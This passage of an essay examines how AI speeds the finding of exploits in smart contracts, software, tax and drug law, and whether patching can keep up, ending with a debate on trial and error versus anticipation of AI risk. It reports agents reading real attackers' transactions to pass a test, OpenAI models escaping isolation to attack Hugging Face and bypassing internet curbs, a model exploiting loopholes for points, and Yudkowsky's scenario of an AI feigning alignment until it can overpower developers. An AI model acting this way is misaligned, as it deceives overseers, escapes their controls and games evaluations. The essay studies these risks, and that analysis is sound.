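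Three tests in 2026 used newer models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 12 more recent attacks. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) drew on 541 incidents from nine blockchains and also asked agents to write patches. MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can't Break The System* describes a test by Matt Gleason and Daejun Park of the investment firm a16z, who gave GPT-5.4 twenty cases in which attackers had manipulated prices.

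| Test | Cases | Exploited | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 34 | 19, three models combined | $4.6 million |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 | 12, Mythos Preview | $35 million |
| Huang and colleagues | 200 | 43.7%, best setup | $57.4 million |
| Gleason and Park | 20 | 2 unaided, 14 with guidance | Not reported |

The amounts taken cannot be compared between rows because they depend mostly on how much money the chosen contracts held. Mythos Preview's perfect score is impressive, but it comes from the model's own developer and covers only 12 cases. The next-best model took about $20 million from the same contracts.

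Gleason and Park's test gives reason to treat all such results with caution. GPT-5.4 at first succeeded in 10 of the 20 cases. The researchers then discovered that the service it used to read source code also gave access to later transactions, and that the agent had looked up what the real attackers did. After they blocked that access, it succeeded in two. Guidance on common types of attack raised this to 14, but the researchers had written the guidance after studying the same 20 cases, so 14 is probably too high for unfamiliar contracts. In every failure, the agent identified the flaw but could not turn it into a profitable sequence of trades.

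In the most discouraging result for patching, Huang and colleagues' best setup wrote a successful exploit in 43.7 per cent of cases but a successful patch in only 23.4 per cent. The two scores measure different tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. But finding an exploit cost only $2.39 a case, and a patch helps only if the contract's owner can install it.

### Who breaks even first

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, argue that attackers have the advantage even if both sides use the same AI, because an attacker earns more from each flaw than a defender who reports it for a bounty. They built an agent that wrote exploits for 26 of 36 past attacks, then used its costs to compare the two sides.

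Their comparison assumes that one contract in 1,000 has an exploitable flaw, that a scan costs $3, and that each side has an even chance of reaching a flaw first. An attacker who wins takes everything within reach, *V* dollars. A defender who wins collects a bounty of 10 per cent. The average profit per scan, in dollars, is

$$\text{attacker} = \frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{2} \times V - 3,$$

$$\text{defender} = \frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{2} \times 0.1V - 3.$$

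The attacker breaks even when *V* is $6,000, and the defender when it is $60,000. The attacker's advantage grows when both sides spend their proceeds on more scans, because a $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw pays for about 3,300.

The tenfold gap between the thresholds comes entirely from the bounty. Cheaper scans would lower both thresholds and leave the ratio at ten, but a bounty of 50 per cent would reduce it to two. The scan by Xiao and colleagues suggests that both thresholds have already fallen. Scanning with GPT-5 cost $1,738 per flaw found, so an attacker with no rivals would have broken even on an exploit that yielded that amount.

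The model's defender is a freelancer who searches other people's contracts. A developer who scans her own contract before launch is in a much better position, because she is not racing anyone to find the flaws. If she counts her customers' losses as her own, on the same assumptions scanning pays if the contract will hold at least $3,000, half the attacker's threshold. Scanning before launch does not help users of old contracts that nobody can change, or of contracts whose anonymous developers have lost interest.

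The model also overstates how well attackers would do, because it leaves out rival thieves, the cost of laundering money and the risk of prison. And it assumes that every scan finds any flaw that is there, although the best AI model in the experiments, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in only 54 per cent of its runs.

Delay matters less than the paper's abstract suggests. In the abstract, Gervais and Zhou put the chance of success at 86–89 per cent for an immediate scan and 6–21 per cent after a week. The first range only measures whether the scan finishes before the historical attack, while the second also requires it to find the exploit. If both ranges include that requirement, a week's delay cuts a defender's chance from 14–47 per cent to 6–21 per cent, a drop of a little over half. Many real attackers were also slow. Half of the flaws that Gervais and Zhou could date had been open for more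 than 24 days before anyone used them.

### Thefts outside the simulator

Investigators suspect that thieves already use AI in this way, but they do not appear to have publicly proved that a model found the flaw behind any particular theft. A public ledger records where stolen coins go, but thieves search for flaws on their own computers.

The strongest suspicions of AI use concern two thefts in April 2026, a little over two weeks apart, that together took almost $600 million. Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* reports that TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, thinks it highly likely that AI helped the attackers, because the attacks were so much more sophisticated than earlier ones. Attacks on decentralised finance, the part of the industry that runs on smart contracts, also nearly doubled from March to April, reaching a record. Most were small,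 which is what cheap automated searches would produce. But one month is weak evidence, and skilled attackers can also improve without AI.

The clearest case of AI finding a valuable flaw had a better outcome, because the developers were able to fix it. According to Bloomberg's *Crypto Token’s 50% Wipeout Shows Magnitude of AI-Hacking Threat*, the security researcher Taylor Hornby used Claude Opus 4.8, a day after its release in May 2026, to find a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that would have let an attacker create unlimited coins. The flaw was in the currency's own software rather than in a smart contract, and experts had missed it for more than four years.

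The price of Zcash still fell by about half after the announcement on 4 June, perhaps partly because Zcash can hide payment details, which makes it hard to check whether someone had already used the flaw. Its founder thinks that no one is likely to have done so, but the developers were still trying to find out after they had fixed the flaw.

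## The cases compared: how speed and number strain the cycle

Patches took from a few weeks to decades in the real cases, and some contracts never got one. The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Time to exploit | Time to patch | Exploits open at once | Who can use them | Losses recovered | Added when patching was too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax shelters | On wide sale within a year or two | 3 years 8 months (Son of BOSS regulation) | Over 100 new schemes a year (Britain, 2012) | Rich clients of specialist advisers | Less than two-thirds (Son of BOSS settlement) | Economic substance doctrine, compulsory disclosure, general anti-avoidance rule |
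| Drug patents | 9 to 12 years after the 1984 Act | 7 to 20 years; some still open | Four main types | Makers of high-earning drugs | Only case by case, through lawsuits | A competition-law standard (*Actavis*) |
| Experiment (simulated) | As little as one round | Before the next round | Up to six a round | One fairly small language model | No real losses | Nothing; the simulated institution could only add rules |
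| Financial markets | Thousandths of a second per order | 5 weeks (trading halts) to 7 months (stub quotes) | At least two in May 2010 | Trading firms, and individuals with suitable software | Only the most extreme trades | Automatic halts, cancelled trades, caps on positions |
| Software | 4 hours from starting work to the first victim (PaperCut) | Median of 43 days to install fully | 4,458 reported flaws with no known patch (Glasswing) | Anyone who can direct AI agents | Stolen data cannot be taken back | Patch deadlines, firewalls |
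| Smart contracts | Under an hour in tests | Often never | Unknown; 2 found in a scan of 2,849 contracts | Anyone who can send a transaction | Rarely | Upgrades, pauses, bounties, one fork |

The times in the second column measure different things in different cases. Drug companies took years to start using their exploits, while Sarao already had his method and only needed to send the orders. The times are therefore more useful for comparing exploitation with patching within one case than for ranking the cases.

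### Schneier's forecast, five years on

Bruce Schneier has argued since 2021 that AI will make tax codes and financial regulations look more like the software row, with fast and numerous exploits. *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) says that human hackers are limited because finding a new exploit takes expertise, time, creativity and luck, and because even unscrupulous people worry about punishment and their reputation. AI systems do not have these limits, so Schneier expected them to change the speed, scale and scope of exploitation. A search that used to take months might take seconds, and computers could then use the result millions of times. The scope would grow because institutions were letting AI make more of their decisions, such as who gets a loan or parole. By the time Harvard Magazine published *Prepare for AI Hackers*, an article about his next book, he had added sophistication, meaning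 exploits that no human would think of.

Schneier doubted that governments could respond. In *When AIs Start Hacking*, a short version of the 2021 essay, he wrote that the IRS could not cope with dozens of new tax loopholes, let alone thousands. He admitted at the time that the scenario was science fiction, though "not stupid science fiction". In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026), adapted from a talk he gave that August, he says it is starting to happen.

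He is right about software. In 2016 a program named Mayhem won a hacking contest among machines, then lost badly in the human version. Ten years later, one person with AI agents broke into hundreds of PaperCut servers in about two days. Schneier writes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and has fixed them. The security agencies of five English-speaking countries warned in June 2026 that assumptions about cyber risk can now go out of date within months, according to The Guardian's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026).

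Schneier worries most about AI systems that exploit rules when nobody has asked them to, because people may never find out. At least one serious incident now partly supports this worry. In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could turn vulnerabilities into working exploits. The company had cut the models off from the internet, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Schneier and a co-author describe the incident in an essay listed in *Essays in the Category "Computer and Information Security"*. The support is only partial because OpenAI had told the models to hack something and had switched off their safety filters. A model that breaks the spirit of a tax law while doing somebody's accounts would be a better example.

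For tax law, his claim is still mostly a forecast. He says he is confident that big investment banks are secretly using AI to search tax codes, but he offers no evidence. The public record has one apparently new straddle plan from o1-preview and the loopholes that the German project reported, far short of hundreds of tax loopholes that would survive in court. The legal philosopher Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, also expects machines to find loopholes before lawyers do.

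In a 2021 essay, Schneier expected the first AI exploits in finance, where rules are easiest to express as formulas. He thought ambiguity would protect most other rules for some time because a computer needs rules in a formal language. He was partly wrong, because language models can now read a statute as it stands, which has weakened that protection. Ambiguity still helps by delaying feedback. An attacker who runs an exploit on a server finds out at once whether it works, but someone with a clever reading of a tax statute may wait years for a judge to decide. Without that feedback, the models in the tax experiments struggled to tell good strategies from bad ones.

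### When speed matters

Faster exploitation does the most harm when the patch comes out before the exploit. Publishing a software patch starts a race between customers and attackers. If a customer takes $p$ days to install the patch and an attacker takes $e$ days to develop an exploit, the customer is exposed for

$$\max(0,\ p - e) \text{ days.}$$

A customer who needs 43 days to install a patch, the median in Verizon's latest figures, is safe from an attacker who needs 60 days to exploit the flaw. If AI cuts the attacker's time to 43 days, the customer is still safe, but every further day saved adds a day of exposure. An attacker who needs only four days has 39 days to break in. Software companies therefore have good reason to worry about speed even where the number of attackers has not changed.

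Tax authorities and legislatures usually start work on a patch only after they have seen the exploit, so they are not in a race of this kind. Designing a shelter in an afternoon instead of six months doesn't give a promoter longer to sell it, but it does mean the next shelter arrives sooner.

Suppose promoters need six months to design a new shelter after each patch, and each patch takes 44 months, as the Son of BOSS regulation did. If they sell one shelter at a time, a new one appears every 50 months. Even if AI cut the design time to zero, a new one would appear every 44 months, or about 14 per cent more often. The effect could be much larger in drug law, where companies took 12 years to start stacking automatic delays and Congress took another seven to stop them. Without the 12-year gap, exploits of that kind would appear every seven years instead of every 19, nearly three times as often.

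These calculations assume one exploit at a time, which favors the rule-maker. But they show that faster discovery has little effect if patching already takes up most of the cycle, and that in slow institutions it does damage mainly by increasing the number of exploits.

Making a patch easier to design also does little for an authority whose slowest step comes later. For the IRS, that step was working through Son of BOSS returns, which took an average of 877 days each. For the prosecutors in the spoofing case, it was proving what Sarao intended, which would have taken just as long even if his software had been ten times faster.

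Markets do have a speed problem during crashes. Schneier calls high-frequency trading a precursor of AI exploitation, because computers carry out strategies designed by people faster than any person could. Exchanges dealt with this by automating part of the response, so they can react to a crash lasting minutes without waiting months for a regulator to act.

Speed affects smart contracts differently. If nobody can patch a contract, the thief has no deadline to beat. The outcome depends on whether a thief or a friendly researcher finds the flaw first, and a faster search helps whichever of them is looking.

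### When number matters

Britain has already faced something close to Schneier's scenario. More than 100 new tax schemes were disclosed each year, and the government could use these disclosures to change the law sooner. It could cope with that many schemes, but they had too many users, and the tax authority still had a backlog of about 41,000 cases.

Schneier's hundreds of loopholes might therefore be less of a shock than he expects if most are variations on a few ideas. Many of the 219 exploits in the hundred-round experiment were reworded versions of earlier ones, and a well-drafted patch or a general doctrine can stop a whole group of variations at once. Some exploits don't need a patch. Schneier's examples include dunking in basketball and certificates of deposit in banking, which both began as ways around the rules and became accepted practice.

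Somebody still has to sort the harmless exploits from the harmful ones, however, and the capacity to do that tends to be fixed. In software, where that capacity has run out, volunteer maintainers spend huge amounts of time on reports, and the US National Vulnerability Database has given up analysing every entry. In both cases the discoveries were real and mostly well meant, so an institution can be overwhelmed without anyone trying to harm it.

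For courts and other public bodies, the evidence is older or more indirect. DoNotPay, a free automated service, helped people contest parking tickets in cities such as London and New York. By 2021, according to *The Coming AI Hackers*, it had helped overturn hundreds of thousands of them. Most of these drivers were presumably not using a loophole. They had a right to appeal, and the service made appealing worth the effort. A public body that can handle its appeals only because most people never file one may therefore be overwhelmed even if nobody finds a new loophole.

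Mass filing can also slow the writing of patches. Before an American agency changes a regulation, it generally has to invite public comments and respond to the significant ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules. Jeff Kao's analysis, cited in Schneier's essay, found that more than a million were probably fake. The essay also cites a 2019 study by Max Weiss in which comments written by software were indistinguishable from comments by people. A company that benefits from a loophole could use such comments to delay the patch, although agencies can group similar comments and answer them together.

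Lawyers are using AI more. In *Hyperlaw*, Thompson (2026) cites a survey across 27 countries in which 40 per cent of lawyers worked in offices that used AI, up from 22 per cent a year earlier. He also cites experiments in which AI made people 12 to 32 per cent faster at legal tasks, and one in which it made law students up to 130 per cent more productive. These figures measure how lawyers work, so they don't establish that courts are receiving more cases.

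### Cheaper lawyers and faster precedent

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues that cheap legal work will change how fast the law develops. Judges in common-law countries partly make the law through precedents, decisions that guide later cases. They can do this only when someone brings a dispute to court, so the pace depends on how many disputes arise and how many go to trial.

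AI has opposing effects on the number of disputes. It helps lawyers write fuller contracts, which settle in advance who pays if something goes wrong. But people may also take less care over a contract if they know they can afford to sue later. Thompson thinks it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger.

He is more confident that a larger share of disputes will reach trial. Suppose Quincy buys a used van from Genevieve, it breaks down, and he claims $6,000 from her. He thinks he has a 70 per cent chance of winning, while she puts it at 50 per cent. A trial would cost each of them $2,000 in legal fees. Quincy expects to gain 0.7 × 6,000 − 2,000 = $2,200 from a trial, so he will accept anything above that. Genevieve expects to lose 0.5 × 6,000 + 2,000 = $5,000, so she will pay anything below that. They could therefore settle for any amount between $2,200 and $5,000.

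Now suppose AI reduces the fees to $500 each. Quincy wants at least $3,700, and Genevieve will pay no more than $3,500. No settlement suits them both, so they go to court. The higher fees had given them a reason to compromise even though they disagreed about who would win.

Thompson expects tort law, which covers harms such as accidents and defamation, to change the most because the people involved rarely have a contract. Courts took decades to adapt liability rules to railways and factory goods, but he thinks they might adapt to driverless cars in ten years or less. He also expects some litigants to present contract disputes as torts to benefit from the faster-moving law, which would be a new loophole.

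More trials could help with loopholes, since a court can reject an abusive reading of a statute only if a case about it comes up. But if the number of judges stays the same, extra cases may lengthen the queue instead of producing more precedents. Trial verdicts also rarely bind other courts, so most precedents come only after an appeal. Cheaper lawyers would not have settled the disagreement among appeals courts over payments between drug companies.

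Thompson recognises that courts may protect themselves by raising filing fees or limiting who may sue. Firedancer's developers did much the same by charging people to submit bug reports. A fee is a crude filter because it stops people who can't afford it as well as those whose claims are wrong.

### What AI makes cheaper

People leave many loopholes unused because the constraints on using them are too great. Victor Fleischer studied these constraints in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), which is about companies that restructure a deal to get better treatment from regulators while keeping its economics much the same. *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, lists the five he identified: legal, professional, ethical and political constraints, and transaction costs.

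Transaction costs are what people spend to find partners, negotiate a deal and carry it out. AI greatly lowers some of these costs. GPT-5 scanned smart contracts for $1.22 each, while a tax lawyer needed at least nine hours to reconstruct a known tax strategy. But a scheme may also need money, which AI does not supply. Patterson and Nix each put in $1.5 million and needed a bank to lend far more. By SEBI's account, Jane Street had to lose 620 million rupees on shares and futures in one day to make its profit on options.

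The need for partners also constrains exploitation. A bank that lends to a tax shelter has a reputation and a licence to protect, and AI does not make it more willing to risk them. A thief who attacks a smart contract needs nobody's consent, which is one reason exploits spread more easily in code than in tax law.

Professional constraints come from lawyers and accountants who refuse to approve a scheme because they could lose their reputation or their right to practise. Someone who gets a plan from a language model can avoid asking them. This probably changes little for large schemes, because Schneier expects professionals to check the models' ideas, justify them and sell them to rich clients. It could matter more for small taxpayers, who could never afford professional advice.

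AI may weaken ethical constraints without changing anyone's values. A business owner who would refuse to sign a fake loan might tell a model to "minimise my tax" and not read the details. Consistent with this worry, Liu and colleagues' model often refused to look for loopholes when told to, but used them when told only to earn points.

The deterrent effect of a legal penalty depends on its size multiplied by the chance of paying it. As more people use a loophole, the penalty stays the same but that chance falls, so the legal constraint weakens. Suppose a scheme saves $100,000 in tax and costs $20,000 in fees, and the tax authority can audit 600 people. Anyone it audits has to repay the tax with a 40 per cent penalty, $140,000 in all.

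If 1,000 people use the scheme, each has a 60 per cent chance of an audit. The expected bill is 0.6 × 140,000 = $84,000, and with the fees the scheme costs more than it saves. If 6,000 people use it, the chance falls to 10 per cent and the expected bill to $14,000. Each user then gains $66,000 on average, although the law and the number of auditors are the same. If AI also cuts the fee to $2,000, the gain rises to $84,000. A deterrent that works against a few users can therefore fail against many, unless the authority can deal with them in bulk, as the IRS did with its settlement offer.

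In a share market, traders who notice that the same asset has two prices buy at the lower one and sell at the higher one until the gap closes, so imitators soon use up the profit. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, points out that the gap between two legal treatments of the same deal does not close this way, because the regulation that causes it remains. The thousandth person to claim a tax deduction gets the same deduction as the first. The first thief to exploit a smart contract, however, may leave nothing for others to take. Easier searching for loopholes therefore threatens public funds most where many people can repeat the same exploit in full.

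Political constraints are the least likely to weaken. If a company's tax saving looks outrageous, voters may complain and legislators may act, however the company found it. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, which uses examples such as Uber's treatment of drivers as non-employees, adds two more limits. One is social licence, the public acceptance a business needs to keep operating. The other is that a country's laws come bundled with its resources. A company can use a model to find the country with the loosest rules in seconds, but it may not want to give up the customers, staff and courts of the country where it is now.

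### Loopholes that everybody knows about

There is a good case that AI would change little, because finding loopholes was seldom the hard part. American investment-fund managers receive much of their pay as a share of the fund's profits, known as carried interest, and can often pay tax on it as a capital gain. At the top federal rates, ignoring other taxes, a manager would owe $2 million on $10 million of carried interest instead of $3.7 million. Nobody needs AI to find this loophole. Schneier notes that lobbying has kept it open for decades, though several administrations have tried to close it.

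A commenter on *When AIs Start Hacking* went further, arguing that the flaws in the tax code are intentional, "bought and paid for" by people who do not want them fixed. On this view, an AI that found a thousand more flaws would only add to those that legislators already ignore.

The history of drug patents supports a milder version of the argument. Late patent listings and product hopping were both publicly visible for years, so better detection would not have helped much against them.

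The argument is much weaker for code. Firefox's developers wanted to fix the browser's vulnerabilities and did so once they knew about them. The flaw in Zcash survived for more than four years because experts had missed it, not because anyone lobbied to keep it. The tax shelter Son of BOSS falls somewhere in between. The IRS opposed the shelter as soon as it understood how it worked, but needed an informant to help uncover it and years to deal with it.

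AI could change how many people use even the loopholes that everybody knows about. Many tax strategies are now worth the trouble only for people who can pay expensive advisers. The reader who thought the flaws were intentional also expected AI to open them to anyone with access to the technology. Schneier instead expects the benefits to go mainly to people who are already powerful, because they control the systems.

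If the reader is right, the politics could also change, but it is hard to say in which direction. Legislators would find it harder to ignore a loophole that costs the government a hundred times as much, but it would also have a hundred times as many users, who vote and would see the patch as a tax rise.

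## When the first exploit cannot be undone

Fast or frequent exploits do less lasting damage if people can make up for the losses afterwards, but some losses are permanent. Scholars of risk have long disagreed about whether it makes sense to wait for mistakes and learn from them when the first one might cause a permanent loss.

### Learning from small errors

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for learning from failure in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. Patching loopholes after the fact is resilience in this sense. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he thought resilience was usually better.

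His main reason was that people cannot tell in advance which of the many dangers they imagine will turn out to be real, as he says in a passage quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book. Someone has to try things and see what goes wrong. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) quotes his advice to sample the unknown "in small doses", so that people stay practised at dealing with surprises.

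Wildavsky had defended this view in a letter to *American Scientist* four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident began. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand for a guarantee against mistakes before anyone tries a technology. He wrote that first models are rarely reliable and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. He added that if caution makes energy more expensive, poor people suffer most, in their health as well as their income.

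Requiring proof of safety in advance can also harm people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year but has a rare side effect that kills 50 people a year. Two more years of trials would reveal the side effect. If the regulator waits, 2,000 people die without the drug to prevent 100 deaths. The families of the 2,000 may never hear that the drug existed, so they are less likely than the families of the 100 to know whom to blame.

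The same reasoning applies to laws. If Congress had refused to pass the Hatch-Waxman Act until it had foreseen every exploit, Americans might have waited decades for cheap generic drugs. Wildavsky's argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can tell in advance which imaginable dangers are real.
2. Small trials reveal the real ones at a cost that people can survive.
3. Trying to prevent every imaginable danger uses up resources and blocks benefits, some of which would have saved lives.
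4. Therefore, as long as errors stay small enough to survive, people become safer by making them and correcting them than by demanding guarantees.

Short thinks Wildavsky takes this too far. Some of the improvement in public health came from governments that monitored hazards, which is a form of anticipation. Wildavsky also adds up benefits and harms across society without considering who suffers the harm. People may not accept being harmed by a small error so that everyone else can learn from it.

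### The condition that errors stay small

Wildavsky stated the exception himself in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, a 1978 essay written with Sanford Weiner. In a world where the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, he and Weiner wrote, people would have to anticipate any difficulty they could not recover from. But the two also warned that imaginable disasters are potentially limitless, so trying to prevent them all could exhaust the resources needed for the real ones. In his letter a year later, Wildavsky proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous disasters.

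By 1988 he was using a different test. According to Short, he prefers anticipation in the book only when people can both predict a change and know what to do about it. The tests conflict when a danger would be impossible to survive but is also hard to predict. People should prevent such a danger under the earlier test, but under the later one they probably cannot do so sensibly.

Errors also stay small only if they happen separately. A hundred schools that all use PaperCut have the same vulnerability on the same day. If each had written its own printing software, they would have made different mistakes, and the others could learn from the first school to be broken into. Short makes the general point that backup systems help only if they do not fail for the same reason as what they back up.

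### Failures that leave nobody to learn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the exception to humanity as a whole. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and dangerous animals by trial and error because there were always survivors. His argument against relying on that method here is short:

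1. Trial and error works by using the experience of one failure to prevent the next.
2. After an existential catastrophe, nobody is in a position to use the experience.
3. Therefore, trial and error cannot protect people from existential catastrophes, and they have to anticipate them instead.

His earliest man-made example is the first test of an atomic bomb, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. This later proved physically impossible, but setting off a bomb was not a safe way to find out.

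In a later paper, Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), puts a number on the stakes. If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, at least $10^{16}$ people could still live. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8} \text{ lives,}$$

or a hundred million. This calculation counts a life that may never begin as equal to one already under way, an assumption that many philosophers reject. Wildavsky had objected to similar reasoning in 1979, complaining that it gives the future unlimited weight and penalises people alive now. The argument about trial and error does not need such numbers, though. The deaths of everyone now alive would be reason enough to want to get the precautions right the first time.

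Bostrom concedes that few institutions could manage this. Officials might use speculative threats to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and a clumsy attempt at prevention could even increase the risk. Wildavsky also feared what governments would do in the name of safety, but Bostrom sees no alternative to trying.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a more specific argument about AI in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He is concerned with systems much more intelligent than people whose goals differ from the ones their developers intended. Set out as premises, the argument is:

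1. Above some level of ability, an AI system with the wrong goals could kill everyone.
2. Developers can learn from their failures only below that level.
3. Some of the most serious problems will first appear above it, or will return there after developers seem to have fixed them.
4. Therefore, developers have to succeed on their first attempt above that level, using methods they could test only below it.

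Yudkowsky does not object to trial and error in principle. He thinks people could solve the problem within a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts. He disagrees with someone like Wildavsky about whether the errors will stay small enough, which depends mostly on the first and third premises. The first is that such a system could overpower humanity, which the essay illustrates with scenarios about self-replicating machines. No experiment has tested this premise, and according to Yudkowsky no full test could be safe.

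### Permanent losses that people survive

A loss can be permanent without being a catastrophe. Bostrom allows for this by rating how many people a risk affects separately from how badly it affects them. His examples include the destruction of one Picasso painting and the extinction of one species of beetle, both irreversible losses that very few people would notice.

| Kind of loss | Example | What people can do afterwards |
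|---|---|---|
| Quick to reverse | Trades at extreme prices in the 2010 flash crash | Cancel them |
| Slow to reverse | Tax avoided through Son of BOSS | Collect it years later, with interest |
| Permanent but survivable | Medical records that an intruder publishes | Compensate the patients and protect other records |
| Fatal to some people | A patient dies because a patent exploit kept a drug expensive | Protect other patients |
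| Fatal to everyone | Human extinction | Nothing |

A late patch may not repair the damage from lost tax revenue or leaked data, but the lost revenue can still be repaid. Suppose a taxpayer avoids $1 million and the government borrows that sum for five years at 4 per cent, which costs about $217,000 in interest. If a court then orders the taxpayer to pay the tax with the same interest, the government has lost almost nothing except its legal costs. No payment can make a patient's published psychiatric notes private again, because anyone may have kept a copy. A stolen password is less serious, since its owner can change it.

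A loss that is slow to reverse can become permanent if the delay is too long. The IRS lost its chance to collect from some tax-shelter users when the legal time limit expired. The same exploit can cause both reversible and permanent losses. When a drug company delays a generic, an insurer loses money that it might recover in court, while a patient who cannot afford the brand may lose her health. Occasionally people reverse a loss that looked permanent, as Ethereum's users did with the DAO fork.

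Permanent harm alone does not defeat the patching cycle, which only needs survivors who can learn from the loss and change the rule. Balancer's users may never get their money back, but other developers can still check their contracts for the same rounding error. This is a good reply to anyone who extends Bostrom's argument to every irreversible loss, but not to Bostrom himself, who restricts it to losses that leave nobody able to recover. The first victims also gain little from a fix that protects others.

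### Warnings and staged trials

Defenders of trial and error also argue that smaller failures usually come before a large one of the same kind, so people can learn from them and avoid the large one. Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts, for example, help scientists estimate the chance of one large enough to destroy humanity. He adds that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

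Industrial technology provides better evidence for the defenders. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, studied how the United States handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and global warming. They expected to find that regulators had done badly, but found a fairly sensible process and no catastrophe. The Three Mile Island accident exposed faults in the plant's design, maintenance, management and operation. Yet the average radiation dose to people living within fifty miles was less than 1 per cent of their annual dose from natural and other background sources. The industry could therefore learn about these faults from an accident that did little harm to public health.

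Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that the record might partly reflect luck, or that some of the harm might not have appeared yet. The record also covers only the United States. In 1984, a leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people. And no study of past technologies could include human extinction, so a clean record is weaker evidence about the worst risks than about moderate ones.

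The sociologist Steve Fuller is more confident. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he argues that people lack the power to build a weapon that would kill everyone, but can recover from errors in the normal advance of science. In another IEET essay, he complains that Bostrom treats risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. But the dispute is about a technology that might be far more powerful than earlier ones, and past recoveries are weak evidence about that.

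A more practical reply is to limit how large early errors can be. Morone and Woodhouse agree with Bostrom that waiting for errors is a poor strategy when the damage could be irreversible and affect huge areas. It also works badly when feedback is slow. Persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took about 25 years to accumulate. Morone and Woodhouse found that regulators often limited the possible damage first, proceeded cautiously while they knew little, and ran tests instead of waiting for experience. Genetic engineering followed roughly this path. Researchers ran thousands of laboratory experiments before they began to move it into the open environment.

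Staged trials work well against faults that show up at random. Suppose an AI system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 tasks, and its developer tries it on 30,000 tasks in which mistakes can do little harm. The chance that the mistake never appears is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{30{,}000} \approx 0.05.$$

The trial therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of exposing the fault while it is still easy to fix. The developer can then fix it, repeat the trial, and give the system access to slightly more important work.

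But staging takes time, and Yudkowsky doubts that developers will have enough. According to MIRI's essay, five more developers will be able to destroy the world with AI within two years of the first. A cautious company therefore could not make the world safe just by testing its own system slowly. This objection would be much weaker if governments could make every developer follow the same stages.

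### When more is at stake

The calculation above assumes that the system will behave the same way later as it does in the trial. If the dangerous behaviour occurs only when the system controls real money, then 30,000 tasks without real money will not reveal it, and neither will running more of them. The trial may even make the developer more confident in the system.

Companies and people already behave this way. Drug makers mostly saved their patent exploits for drugs that earned a lot. If Congress had first tried the Hatch-Waxman Act on a few minor medicines, it might have seen hardly any abuse and concluded that the law was sound. A dishonest bookkeeper can likewise handle the petty cash faithfully for years to gain control of the main account, and steal only then.

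This is the strongest objection to the case for small trials, and MIRI's essay applies it to AI. A system that understood its situation might act as its developers wished until it expected to be able to defeat them. Its first real opportunity to do so would come only when failure was already fatal. Developers could simulate that opportunity harmlessly and train the system not to take it, but Yudkowsky expects the patch to fail in a much more intelligent system. The simulation would help only if developers foresaw the problem, reproduced it accurately and found a solution that still worked later.

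Those requirements are demanding, but his case that developers will miss many problems rests partly on a guess. He supposes that about half of the serious problems will appear before deliberate deception does, and the rest after. There is no evidence for this, and if deception appeared very late, developers would have seen most of the other problems first.

Waiting is also risky for the exploiter. A thief who leaves a flawed smart contract alone until it holds more money may find that another thief has emptied it. Similarly, developers may change or replace an AI system while it waits for a better opportunity. If many systems had bad goals, some would probably act too early and alert people to the problem. Yudkowsky answers that sufficiently advanced systems might cooperate against people, which is even harder to test than his claim about waiting.

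AI may justify anticipation more than most threats do. Baum (2015) compared reducing risk with building resilience and found that each could work against some unfamiliar catastrophes. For AI, he suggests that making the threat less likely may be more effective than preparing to recover from it. This fits Wildavsky's 1978 exception better than his general preference for resilience.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives both sides some evidence. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the company paused some training and added safeguards, but in September another agent got past a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI then extended the pause to all tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

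People who trust in learning from errors can point out that these failures were small, that people noticed and survived them, and that the company responded more firmly the second time. But the first safeguards also did not prevent a second breach, which Yudkowsky's side can compare to his warning that problems may return after a patch. The comparison is loose, because the second agent may have used an unrelated weakness.

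Neither incident tests whether a more capable system would wait until it could do irreversible damage. These agents acted while OpenAI could still stop them. A system waiting for a better opportunity would not have caused an incident for anyone to learn from.

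## Whether rule-makers can use the same AI to keep up

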